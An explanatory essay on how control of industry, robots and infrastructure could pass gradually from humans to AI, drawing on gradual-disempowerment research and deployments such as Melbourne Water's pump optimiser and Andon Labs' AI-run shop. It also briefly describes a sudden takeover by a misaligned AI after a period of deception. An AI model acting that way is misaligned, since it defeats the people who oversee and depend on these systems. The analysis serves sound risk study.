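# How control of industry, robots and infrastructure could pass gradually from humans to AI systems

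## What it means to control physical systems

Utilities and manufacturers have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) run physical equipment such as pumps, filters and chemical dosing. Some researchers argue that many small handovers like these could add up until people no longer control the industry and infrastructure they depend on, even though nobody decided to give up that control. This is part of a wider claim, called gradual disempowerment, that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Judging that claim requires a clear idea of what it means to control a machine, which a pumping station outside Melbourne largely illustrates.

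### From advice to command

Six electric pumps lift water from Sugarloaf Reservoir into the Winneke treatment plant, north-east of Melbourne. Many combinations of pumps and speeds will deliver the same flow, but some use much more power than others. In 2017 an analyst at Melbourne Water, the utility that runs the plant, began work on a program that searches seven years of operating records for the cheapest combination at the current reservoir level. Russell Riding, who leads the utility's automation team, says staff set the flow and the program picks the pumps and their speeds, recalculating whenever the flow target, the reservoir level or the list of working pumps changes. He estimates that since early 2018 the program has saved about 20 per cent of the station's power, or $200,000 a year.

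The software is modest, little more than a search through past data. But Water Source's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs* quotes Riding as saying that its settings go to the pumps "without any human intervention", and that puts it at the top of a scale. The delegation level of an AI system is how much it may do. Riding describes no earlier stage at Winneke, but one can imagine the utility climbing to the same point with the same pumps:

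1. Advise. The program displays a recommendation, say pumps 1, 4 and 5 at certain speeds, and an operator who agrees with it enters the settings by hand.
2. Act after approval. The program prepares the commands and sends them once an operator confirms.
3. Act unless vetoed. The program announces a change, waits perhaps five minutes, and goes ahead if nobody cancels.
4. Act alone. The program sends the settings as soon as it has calculated them, and staff learn of the change from a screen or a log.

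The seemingly small step from requiring an operator's approval to giving them only a veto reverses what happens when they don't respond. If the operator is busy, asleep or confused, a proposed change goes ahead instead of being blocked.

Some companies are partway through this shift. Engineers at Johnson & Johnson and L'Oréal get advice on temperatures and pressures from software made by Basetwo, a Toronto startup that is working to let the software control the equipment directly, according to *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025). A guest column in Water Online (2026) describes how the final stage might look at a treatment plant, where an AI agent changes a setting itself and logs its reasons for a manager to review later.

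The water plant in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000, illustrates the difference between software that forecasts and software that controls equipment. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that forecasts values such as the pressure on a filter membrane, using logs from 480 sensor channels, read once a second, at a filtration pilot in the plant. The software did not act on the plant, but the paper describes such forecasts as a step toward closed-loop control, in which a system measures, decides and acts on equipment without a person in between. The plant also uses a commercial system from the Edmonton firm RL Core. Hemmadi found that this system adjusted the treatment chemicals and how often the filters were washed, within ranges that the operators set.

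Those ranges matter as much as the level. Melbourne's program chooses the pumps on its own but does not control the flow, so a statement that an AI acts alone is of little use unless it also specifies what the AI controls and within which limits. Official guidance uses a coarser division. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which separates passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control.

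### The control loop

Melbourne's program controls pumps through older machinery that engineers call operational technology, which is the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) points out, this kind of software acts directly on the physical world, so a fault in it can injure people or wreck equipment.

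The basic unit of operational technology is the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. This changes the flow, which the sensor then measures again. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. In manual mode, a person does the controller's work, reading the gauge and turning the valve.

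Control loops can also be stacked, with one loop supplying the set point for another. At Winneke the lower level is a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that starts, stops and regulates the pumps. The optimising program writes pump choices and speeds into that computer's memory, and the operators above it set the flow target. Giving AI more to do in a plant like this mostly means moving it up the stack. Ordinary automation has long adjusted the motors, so the open questions are who picks the pumps, who sets the flow, and eventually who works out how much water the city needs.

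Some plants also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the main controller does. For example, a pressure switch can cut the power before a pipe bursts. Winneke's logic controller similarly rejects erroneous values from the program and shuts down faulty pumps. But those checks run inside the main controller, and a true safety system has to keep working when the main controller malfunctions.

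### Four tests of practical control

People have practical control of a physical system when they can see what it is doing, understand it, change or stop it in time, and manage without it. Each ability has to be tested separately, because people can have some of them at a plant and lack others.

To see what a system is doing, operators need accurate, current information about it. Winneke's staff get alarms on their control screens and a dashboard that plots power against flow in near real time. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes "loss of view", loss of control, and false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action. Operators can also lose sight of the system while every instrument works. CISA warns that those who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it.

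Understanding a system takes more than a full set of readings. When Melbourne's program first ran five pumps where staff were used to running one, some staff doubted that this could save power. People who knew how pumps behave could work out the reason. The designers of the original three pumps had expected a low reservoir, but the water was usually high, which suited three newer pumps better. With more complex systems, people may not be able to work out the reason for a choice. CISA notes that large language models and deep-learning systems are often opaque, and says it is an open question whether the tools for explaining them would be adequate in industrial plants.

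Whether operators can stop or change a system in time depends on how fast the physical process moves, as well as on whether they have the means to intervene. They have hours to respond to a slowly falling reservoir, but perhaps only seconds to respond to a pressure surge. CISA advises caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The number of decisions matters too. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore co-founder Martha White says that nobody can sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes. Nobody could seriously review changes at that rate either, since it would mean 288 approvals a day.

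Running a system without its AI is different from running it without any automation. If the optimiser at Winneke stops responding, the logic controller raises an alarm and returns the station to its normal automatic control, so the station can run without its AI. Riding does not discuss whether people could run it without any automation. That would require a manual fallback, meaning the staff, skills and equipment needed to run a system without its automation. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause workers to lose those skills.

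The previous test depends on this last one. A city cannot go without water for long, so if its pumps run only under the AI, nobody will dare to press the stop button, even though it still works.

### Owning the pumps

Ownership, authority and practical control are distinct. An owner has the legal right to use equipment, sell it and keep the proceeds. Authority is the right to give orders about the equipment, which a council or regulator may hold without owning it. Practical control depends on whether those orders in fact take effect.

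A hypothetical town the size of Drayton Valley rents a pump optimiser from an outside supplier. The town still owns its pumps and holds the licence to operate them. The control-room screen shows only a green light and the month's savings, while the detailed readings go to the supplier's servers. The supplier keeps its method secret, so nobody in town can tell why pump 3 has run all week. Settings change every few minutes, but the only way to halt the program is to call a phone line that closes at six. The two operators who knew how to run the station by hand have retired, and the old control software does not support the newest pumps. The council could lawfully vote tonight to run the station differently, but nothing would change until the supplier acted. The town fails all four tests of control, even though it has kept its ownership and its licence.

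The story is invented, but its details come from real procurement. Melbourne Water turned down outside suppliers partly because, in Riding's account, many of their products were "black boxes" and the suppliers often could not offer support around the clock. CISA adds that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The real Drayton Valley made different arrangements. Hemmadi reports that its software runs on servers at the plant and that the operators set the limits. CISA tells plant owners to write into their contracts the conditions for switching AI features off, and to let the operator control the switch. Ownership helps because a town can refuse to sign a contract without these terms, but if it never asks for them, owning the pumps will not give it practical control.

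In the invented town, the supplier's engineers can still see, understand and stop the pumps. Control has passed from one group of people to another, which may be bad for the town but is an old kind of problem. Humans would lose control only if the engineers also failed the tests, say because AI systems wrote the optimiser, maintained it and answered the telephone.

A broader definition gives a different verdict on the same town. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They name four requirements:

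- people must be able to set goals and reset them;
- the system must have a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention;
- it needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it;
- the goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with one another and with the goal of the whole.

Chin and colleagues' framework does not require people to control the AI itself. While nothing goes wrong, the town therefore counts as being in control, because it wants clean water and reliably gets it. Under the four tests, it is not in control. The two approaches agree much more once something goes wrong. A burst main, or a council that wants to ration water in a drought, would show that the town can neither absorb a shock nor change its goal, and Chin and colleagues would then also say that it had lost control. The definitions can also disagree about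 a town that has full control of its pumps but an empty reservoir. It passes the four tests, but it is not in control under Chin and colleagues' definition because it cannot get the water it wants.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish humans losing control from AI gaining it, which most writing on the subject merges. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop one or more AI systems. But humans can also lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining it. For example, if the supplier goes bankrupt and its program's settings gradually become unsuitable, the town loses control of its water supply even though no AI has gained control of it.

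### Gradual transfer and sudden takeover

One town in this position can borrow engineers from the next, but the problem is serious if most towns, factories and power grids reach it at the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no machine makes a coordinated bid for power. It argues that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces both.

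Their argument is about whole societies, but a similar argument applies to physical systems. Mechanics and operators have power over a pumping station that needs them, even when nobody consults them, because it stops if they stay at home. Each repair or decision that no longer needs a person weakens that power, regardless of who is formally in charge. Kulveit and colleagues discuss infrastructure at the extreme end of their account, where an economy built around AI activity no longer maintains what humans need to live.

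In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how society might slowly lose the ability to steer its course as machines got better at pursuing measurable targets. In 2021, Andrew Critch shifted the focus from single AIs to the interactions among many companies and AI systems. In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell classified society-wide AI risks by who is responsible for them, and included harms for which no one in particular is responsible. Kulveit and colleagues extended this work to culture and the state, citing Christiano for the point that AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee.

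In a sudden takeover, by contrast, a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception. At the pumping station, the controls would stop responding one night. A gradual transfer would instead happen through twenty years of purchase orders, each of which saved money and could have been reversed at the time. No one could say exactly when control passed or who was responsible. Kulveit and colleagues expect that strong growth could mask the shift, so the usual indicators may look excellent throughout.

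Takeover and gradual disempowerment also call for different remedies. The natural defence against a takeover is to make each AI system do what its designers intend, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Operators still get out of practice when an optimiser obeys every instruction. The two dangers can combine, because a misaligned system would have far less to overcome in a plant where nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand.

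## Where AI already commands physical equipment

Melbourne's pump program is one of many systems that command physical equipment without waiting for a person. As of late 2026, others drive mine trucks and taxis, cool data centres and carry shelves around warehouses. In San Francisco, an AI system orders a shop's stock and tells its staff when to work. But many of these systems contain little of what people now call AI, and most of those that rely on it control only a few settings.

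### Rules, learning and language models

In fixed-rule automation, engineers write down in advance what the machine does in each situation. Thermostats work this way, as do robot arms that repeat the same weld all day. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, often in a simulator, so nobody wrote the rule it follows. An agent built on a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, is more open-ended. It receives a goal in ordinary words, then picks each step and carries it out with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card.

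Model predictive control, which refineries have used since the 1970s, falls between software that follows fixed rules and software that learns. Engineers fit a mathematical model to measurements from the plant, for example of how a furnace's temperature responds to its fuel valve. Every minute or so, the software calculates the series of adjustments that should best meet its targets, makes the first one, measures the result and calculates again. In a 2003 survey, the chemical engineers Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 installations. These controllers act on their own and get their numbers from data, but people chose the form of the model and the goal, and can read both. People who say that AI runs a refinery may be referring to this technique.

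### Chemical plants, cooling and power grids

A better-documented case of a learned controller comes from a chemical plant in Japan. In early 2022 the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, and its control supplier Yokogawa let a program run a distillation column for 35 days. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score for good results. The program had to hold a liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies said ordinary automation had not been able to do this, so experienced operators had set the valves by hand. ENEOS Materials adopted the program permanently in 2023, after almost a year of testing.

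The program acts alone, but only on the valves of one column. Operators run the rest of the plant and can return the valves to manual control. Suppliers advertise many more installations of learned control, but plant owners have published few results, so the total is uncertain.

Between 2016 and 2018, Google went from having AI recommend changes to its data-centre cooling to letting AI make them. At first, operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. The 2018 version read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how each possible change would affect energy use, and sent the best one to the local control system, which checked it against the operators' limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the cooling then went back to ordinary rules. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent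 in a pilot in one data-centre region. Technicians still set the temperature limits and repair the fans and chillers.

Power grid operators use machine learning mostly for forecasting. Britain's system operator, for example, has used solar forecasts it developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix. These forecasts affect how much backup generation engineers keep ready, but the software can't start a power station.

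The software that gives orders to power stations is mostly conventional optimisation. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT recalculates the output of every available plant at least every five minutes to find the cheapest combination that won't overload a power line. It sends out the results automatically, without an engineer's approval. In Britain, an engineer still approves the instructions for many batteries and small generators, and since late 2023 has been able to send hundreds at the press of a button. Approving that many instructions at once is a weak form of human control. In both places, control-room engineers can override the software and deal with emergencies. Language models have a much smaller role. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to pilot one that would read outage reports for its engineers.

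### Trucks, ports, warehouses and taxis

Driverless trucks have carried ore in open-pit mines since 2008. Rio Tinto, one of the first companies to use them, expected to have more than 130 in Western Australia by 2019, and the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia began using 100 electric ones in May 2025. Central software gives each truck a destination and a route. The truck uses satellite positioning to follow a mapped road and stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. Controllers can halt the trucks remotely, and Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines. People still operate most of the excavators, maintain the roads and repair the trucks.

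The Port of Rotterdam had driverless container carriers by 1993. Most port automation follows fixed rules. Software decides where each container goes and which vehicle fetches it, and the vehicles navigate by markers in the pavement. A 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, put the number of automated container terminals worldwide at roughly 50. Many more ports have automated some of the work. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that all ten of the largest American container ports used some form of automation. Remote operators take over the cranes for awkward lifts, and dockworkers still fasten containers to ships.

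In July 2025 Amazon said it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, across more than 300 sites. Most of these machines carry shelves or packages across a fenced floor. Amazon also introduced a learned model that coordinates their routes, which it expected to cut travel time by 10 per cent. The model does not control what customers order or when the building opens. Technicians who enter the fenced area wear a vest that signals the robots to slow down and keep clear. Other workers pick items, pack boxes and deal with anything the robots drop.

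Robotaxis give learned software more freedom than any of these, because they share streets with people who haven't agreed to follow the system's rules. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's software steers, brakes and chooses the route with nobody in the driver's seat. A passenger can request that the car pull over. Remote staff can answer queries the software sends or suggest a path around an obstacle, but Waymo says they do not drive the car. People also clean, charge and repair the cars, and collect them when they get stuck.

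### Five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the most complete count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the number in use worldwide at 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the IFR's more exact figure of almost 5.08 million, with 712,000 of them in the European Union. China has around 2 million, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Factories installed about 603,000 robots during 2025, 59 per cent of them in China.

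The stock is partly an estimate. For most countries, the IFR adds up past sales and assumes that a robot works for 12 years, so the estimate would miss a change in how long owners keep their machines. The stock also includes only industrial robots, which are mostly arms that a factory can program for different jobs. Waymo's cars and Amazon's shelf carriers are not among the 5 million. The IFR counts mobile machines for professional use separately, as service robots. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

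The IFR counts five million industrial robots, but its totals don't separate those that repeat a path an engineer programmed from those that use learned vision or choose their own movements. The totals therefore show how much equipment AI could one day command, but little about how much it commands now. Of the new industrial robots, 59 per cent went to handling materials and tending other machines and 16 per cent to welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. A robot can do many of these jobs by repeating a programmed path.

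Humanoid robots, which companies promote as general-purpose workers, are a very small share of these totals. Only about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to IFR figures reported by DCNews. Customers bought many of them to collect training data, and carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten.

Factories can run without staff on the floor while using very little AI. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run lines where robots make parts for other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time with nobody present. This works because the parts are standard and arrive in known positions. Engineers write the programs, set up each new product and can stop the line, and mechanics come in when something breaks. Nobody publishes a reliable count of such factories, partly because companies use the term "dark factory" for anything from one unattended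 night shift to an entire unattended plant.

### A shop with an AI manager

Language-model agents have so far acted on the physical world mostly through people. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The startup had taken a three-year lease at $7,500 a month (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and it runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

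The AI agent Luna relied on people for tasks it could not do. Andon Labs' staff signed the lease and helped with permits, co-founder Lukas Petersson says in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna hired the shop workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The workers unlock the door, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters, following instructions they receive on Slack.

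Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the voice of the AI agent Luna, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and shifts, mostly without human input, and takes problems such as broken tools to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but outside reports largely agree. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then step in. None of the reports mentions a waiting period in which someone could veto an order before it is placed, so Luna seems to make everyday purchases alone, with people correcting it afterwards.

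Dismissing a worker went differently, because Luna acted only after people prompted it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months gave only warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a blog post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. That seems generous, since by one account Luna barely even advised. LobsterBlog, a newsletter relaying a report in TIME, says Luna first proposed a formal warning and agreed to a dismissal only after a manager made clear that they wanted one.

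The shop has lost money. After about five months, it had made around $20,000 in sales and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Using Anthropic's models cost about $20,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop is "down $62,000", but that figure is probably the remaining balance rather than the loss, since LobsterBlog gives a balance of $61,186.

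Even the smaller loss of about $39,000 looks too low. If the sales income went into the same account, total spending from it was roughly $59,000. Five months of rent ($37,500) and the AI bill would leave only about $1,500 of that for stock and the wages of two or three people. Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs from elsewhere, so the shop's true loss is probably much larger.

Luna made many mistakes that an ordinary shop manager would be unlikely to make. It scheduled nobody for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. It asked $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and that it posted an employee's salary in a public channel. According to etailment, Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow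 labour law. Kaia Rivera, who works there, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss". The experiment has no human-run shop for comparison, and Andon Labs never expected large profits, so the losses alone don't prove that Luna is a bad shopkeeper. The scheduling and legal errors are more informative, because people had to notice and correct them.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems with a different model, Google's Gemini. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that the agent obtained permits and arranged electricity, but also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent all but $5,000 of its budget of more than $21,000, much of it on setup.

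An earlier, simpler business did improve. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small vending business in Anthropic's office. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent because it made too many mistakes. In the second phase, the agent had better tools, including software for keeping customer records, and ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss became rare. But the company changed the set-up throughout, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from better models. A vending machine also needs no shift rota and presumably incurs no rent, and Luna's shop has struggled with both.

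### Delegation levels compared

The industrial systems that act alone have a narrow range of actions, such as adjusting a few valves, changing a cooling set point or choosing a route through a pit. Luna makes a far wider range of decisions, but it depends on employees for every physical task and on Andon Labs to catch its mistakes. No deployment described here combines such a wide range of decisions with machines that could carry them out. The table shows the highest level each kind of system has reached in these examples. "Acts alone" always means within limits that people set.

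| Sector | Delegation level | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Water pumping and treatment | Acts alone on pumps, or on chemical doses and filter washing | Set flow targets and permitted ranges, respond to alarms |
| Refineries and chemical plants | Acts alone on particular valves and set points | Choose targets, run the rest of the plant, handle faults |
| Data-centre cooling | Acts alone on cooling settings | Set temperature limits, switch the AI off if needed, repair equipment |
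| Grid forecasting | Advises | Decide how much backup generation to keep ready |
| Grid dispatch | Acts alone in Texas; acts after approval for many small units in Britain | Override instructions, manage emergencies |
| Mine haulage | Acts alone on assigned routes | Operate excavators, maintain roads and trucks, halt trucks remotely |
| Container ports | Acts alone on routine moves | Take over awkward lifts, fasten containers, make repairs |
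| Factories without floor staff | Acts alone, mostly by fixed rules | Program the line, change products, fix breakdowns |
| Warehouses | Acts alone on robot routes | Pick and pack items, clear faults |
| Robotaxis | Acts alone in traffic | Give remote advice, clean, charge and recover cars |
| AI-run shops | Acts alone on orders, prices and shifts; acts after approval on dismissal | Do all physical work, employ the staff, correct errors |

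## Why operators delegate, and what restrains them

Most operators delegate to machines to save money, prevent injuries or get work done when they can't hire enough people. Competition may then push them to delegate more than they otherwise would. Owners, governments and workers can resist, and in at least one industry they have had some success.

### The gains

Energy savings are among the easiest gains to measure. Melbourne's program cut one pumping station's power use by about a fifth, its manager estimated. Google reported in 2018 that AI control of its data-centre cooling was saving around 30 per cent of the energy, up from 12 per cent nine months earlier. The company had moved from AI advice to direct AI control partly because its operators found the advice took too much effort to carry out by hand.

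Driverless mine trucks save money mostly by working longer, since they don't stop for meals or shift changes. Rio Tinto said in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more in a year than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost around 15 per cent less. It also said the driverless trucks had caused no injuries since it introduced them. Rio Tinto was expanding its use of the trucks and so had an interest in reporting good results, but the safety gain has an obvious cause, since the trucks carry no driver who could be injured.

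Ports have a more mixed record. The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents port employers on the East and Gulf coasts, says modern cranes nearly doubled the volume of a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment (*Port Modernization and Investment in Technology*, 2024). But the International Transport Forum's 2021 report found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation may help most where a terminal has run out of land.

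Robotaxis have the most detailed safety record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Over 270 million miles without a driver, up to the end of June 2026, it reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths the reduction is 95 per cent, but that figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's safety dashboard for the period to March 2026 gives 47 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94 per cent, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. Three more crashes would have lowered the reduction to 88 per cent.

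These are the company's own calculations. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, but Waymo employees wrote that study too. Even if the true effect is much smaller, it would be a strong argument for delegation. If the figures are roughly right, hundreds more people would be injured if a law put human drivers back in these cars.

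In ageing countries, there may be nobody to do some work if a machine doesn't. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million in 2024. The Japanese government has estimated that, without countermeasures, Japan will lack about a third of the truck capacity it needs by 2030, partly because of a new limit on drivers' overtime. Some freight will then go undelivered if every truck must have a driver.

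### How competition pushes delegation further

Operators could keep people in charge of the larger decisions and still get many of these gains, but Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect that operators won't.

Competitive pressure is the most direct reason operators delegate to AI systems. As these systems get better and faster at decisions about investment, supply and production, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't, and may eventually be unable to compete.

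AI labour is also easier to expand than human labour. An operator takes years to train, while a company can copy a working control program for the cost of the computing, run it day and night, and update every copy at once. This makes heavily automated companies attractive to investors. The advantage is smaller in physical industry than in office work, because every refinery and pumping station has its own equipment and engineers must adapt the program to it. Copying also spreads faults. Waymo recalled thousands of cars because they all ran software that could drive past a stopped school bus.

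Kulveit and colleagues call their third incentive "governance gaps". They argue that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow workplace safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. This overstates the difference in heavy industry, where rules about pressure vessels or railway signals apply whether a person or a program is at the controls. But a plant that replaces an operator with software does stop paying payroll tax on that job.

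The last incentive takes effect before the AI is good enough to do the job, because expecting automation can help bring it about. If a plant manager expects software to run the control room in five years, she has little reason to take on an apprentice now for four years of training, and school-leavers who expect the same have little reason to apply. The plant may then have to automate because it has run out of operators.

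An invented example shows when the pressure to delegate becomes decisive. Two plants, Alder and Birch, each make 100,000 tonnes of the same resin a year at a cost of $480 a tonne and sell it for $500. Both install the same AI, which proposes about 40 changes a day to temperatures and feed rates. Alder lets the AI act alone. Birch has an operator approve every change, and conditions have often shifted by the time he approves it, so Birch gets only half the benefit. Birch also needs five extra people, at $100,000 each, to staff the approval desk around the clock.

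| Per tonne | Alder: AI acts alone | Birch: AI acts after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before AI | $480 | $480 |
| Saving from the AI | $30 | $15 |
| Cost of approval staff | none | $5 |
| Cost with AI | $450 | $470 |
| Profit at a price of $500 | $50 | $30 |

At first, Birch earns more than it did before the AI, and its owners may think human approval is worth the $20 a tonne it costs them. Then Alder uses its larger profits to build a second production line and cuts its price to $465 a tonne to find customers for the extra resin. Birch's costs are $470 a tonne, so it loses $5 on every tonne if it matches that price. It can stay open for a few years by putting off spending the part of that $470 set aside to replace worn equipment. It loses its market when a reactor wears out and no bank will lend it the money for a new one.

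Several things could save Birch. If it costs $25 a tonne to ship resin from Alder to Birch's customers, Alder can't undercut Birch, since even resin sold at cost would reach them at $475. A law requiring approval at both plants would remove Alder's advantage. Approval might also pay for itself. If Birch's operators prevent one accident every ten years that would have cost $20 million, they save an average of $2 million a year, or exactly $20 a tonne. But this saving shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, because the operators have fewer accidents to prevent.

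Birch would probably compromise rather than close. It could have operators approve only the two or three largest changes each day and let the rest go ahead unless someone objects, which might recover most of the saving. Competition would then raise the delegation level at Birch without any closure or public decision to mark the change.

Raising the delegation level may be much easier than lowering it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "self-reinforcing dependence", in which AI-run operations set a pace that people can match only by using more AI. If Alder changes its output every few minutes, its suppliers and shippers need software that can respond as quickly, and their own suppliers soon need it too. Eventually, the whole supply chain becomes too complex for people to manage.

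Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to lead to "irreversible entanglement", a state in which people cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. They compare removing AI to shutting off a power grid, which no country can do without immense harm. By then people would also have lost the skills to take over.

Entanglement, however, depends on how hard it would be to withdraw a system, not just on how heavily it is used. A city with thousands of robotaxis can manage without them for a week if it also has buses and ordinary taxis. But a city whose only water plant cannot run by hand is entangled with the one program that runs it. How hard it is to withdraw depends largely on whether anyone has paid to keep an alternative.

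### Owners, governments and slow adoption

The machines in all these examples have human owners, and the economist Tyler Cowen thinks this makes gradual disempowerment unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes him asking why a future with AI wouldn't be decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. Cowen doubts that AI systems in China and America would combine against people, and points out that rich people seldom combine across borders either.

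Governments can also still take machines out of service. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise soon took all its driverless cars off American roads, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. The suspension did little harm to anyone except Cruise, because passengers had other ways to get home.

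Mowshowitz replies that the argument for gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to combine against anyone. He argues that owners who want to make money will hand over control themselves because they will do best by letting the AI decide, and that those who refuse will lose to those who agree. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related example from the researcher Beren Millidge, the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old assets may not be enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly, although the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

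Competition also makes it harder for owners to take back control. Like the town with its pumps in the hypothetical example, they need trained staff and a working manual mode to do so, and an owner under pressure to cut costs may regard both as waste.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how soon any of this could happen. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because inventing a method, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. A later post from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists some of the obstacles companies face, including building products, reorganising their work and dealing with regulation. Narayanan also notes in slides on the same work that tests of an AI model don't show whether a product based on it will be useful.

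The history of automated machinery gives this view some support. Automated container terminals were still rare almost three decades after Rotterdam's first driverless carriers began operating. But adoption can speed up once a product works. According to eWeek, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, although reaching 10,000 had taken well over a decade of development.

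Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks slow adoption would only postpone the outcome. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he considers what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, which he says current systems are far from being able to do. Since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he regards a few years' delay in adopting it as unimportant.

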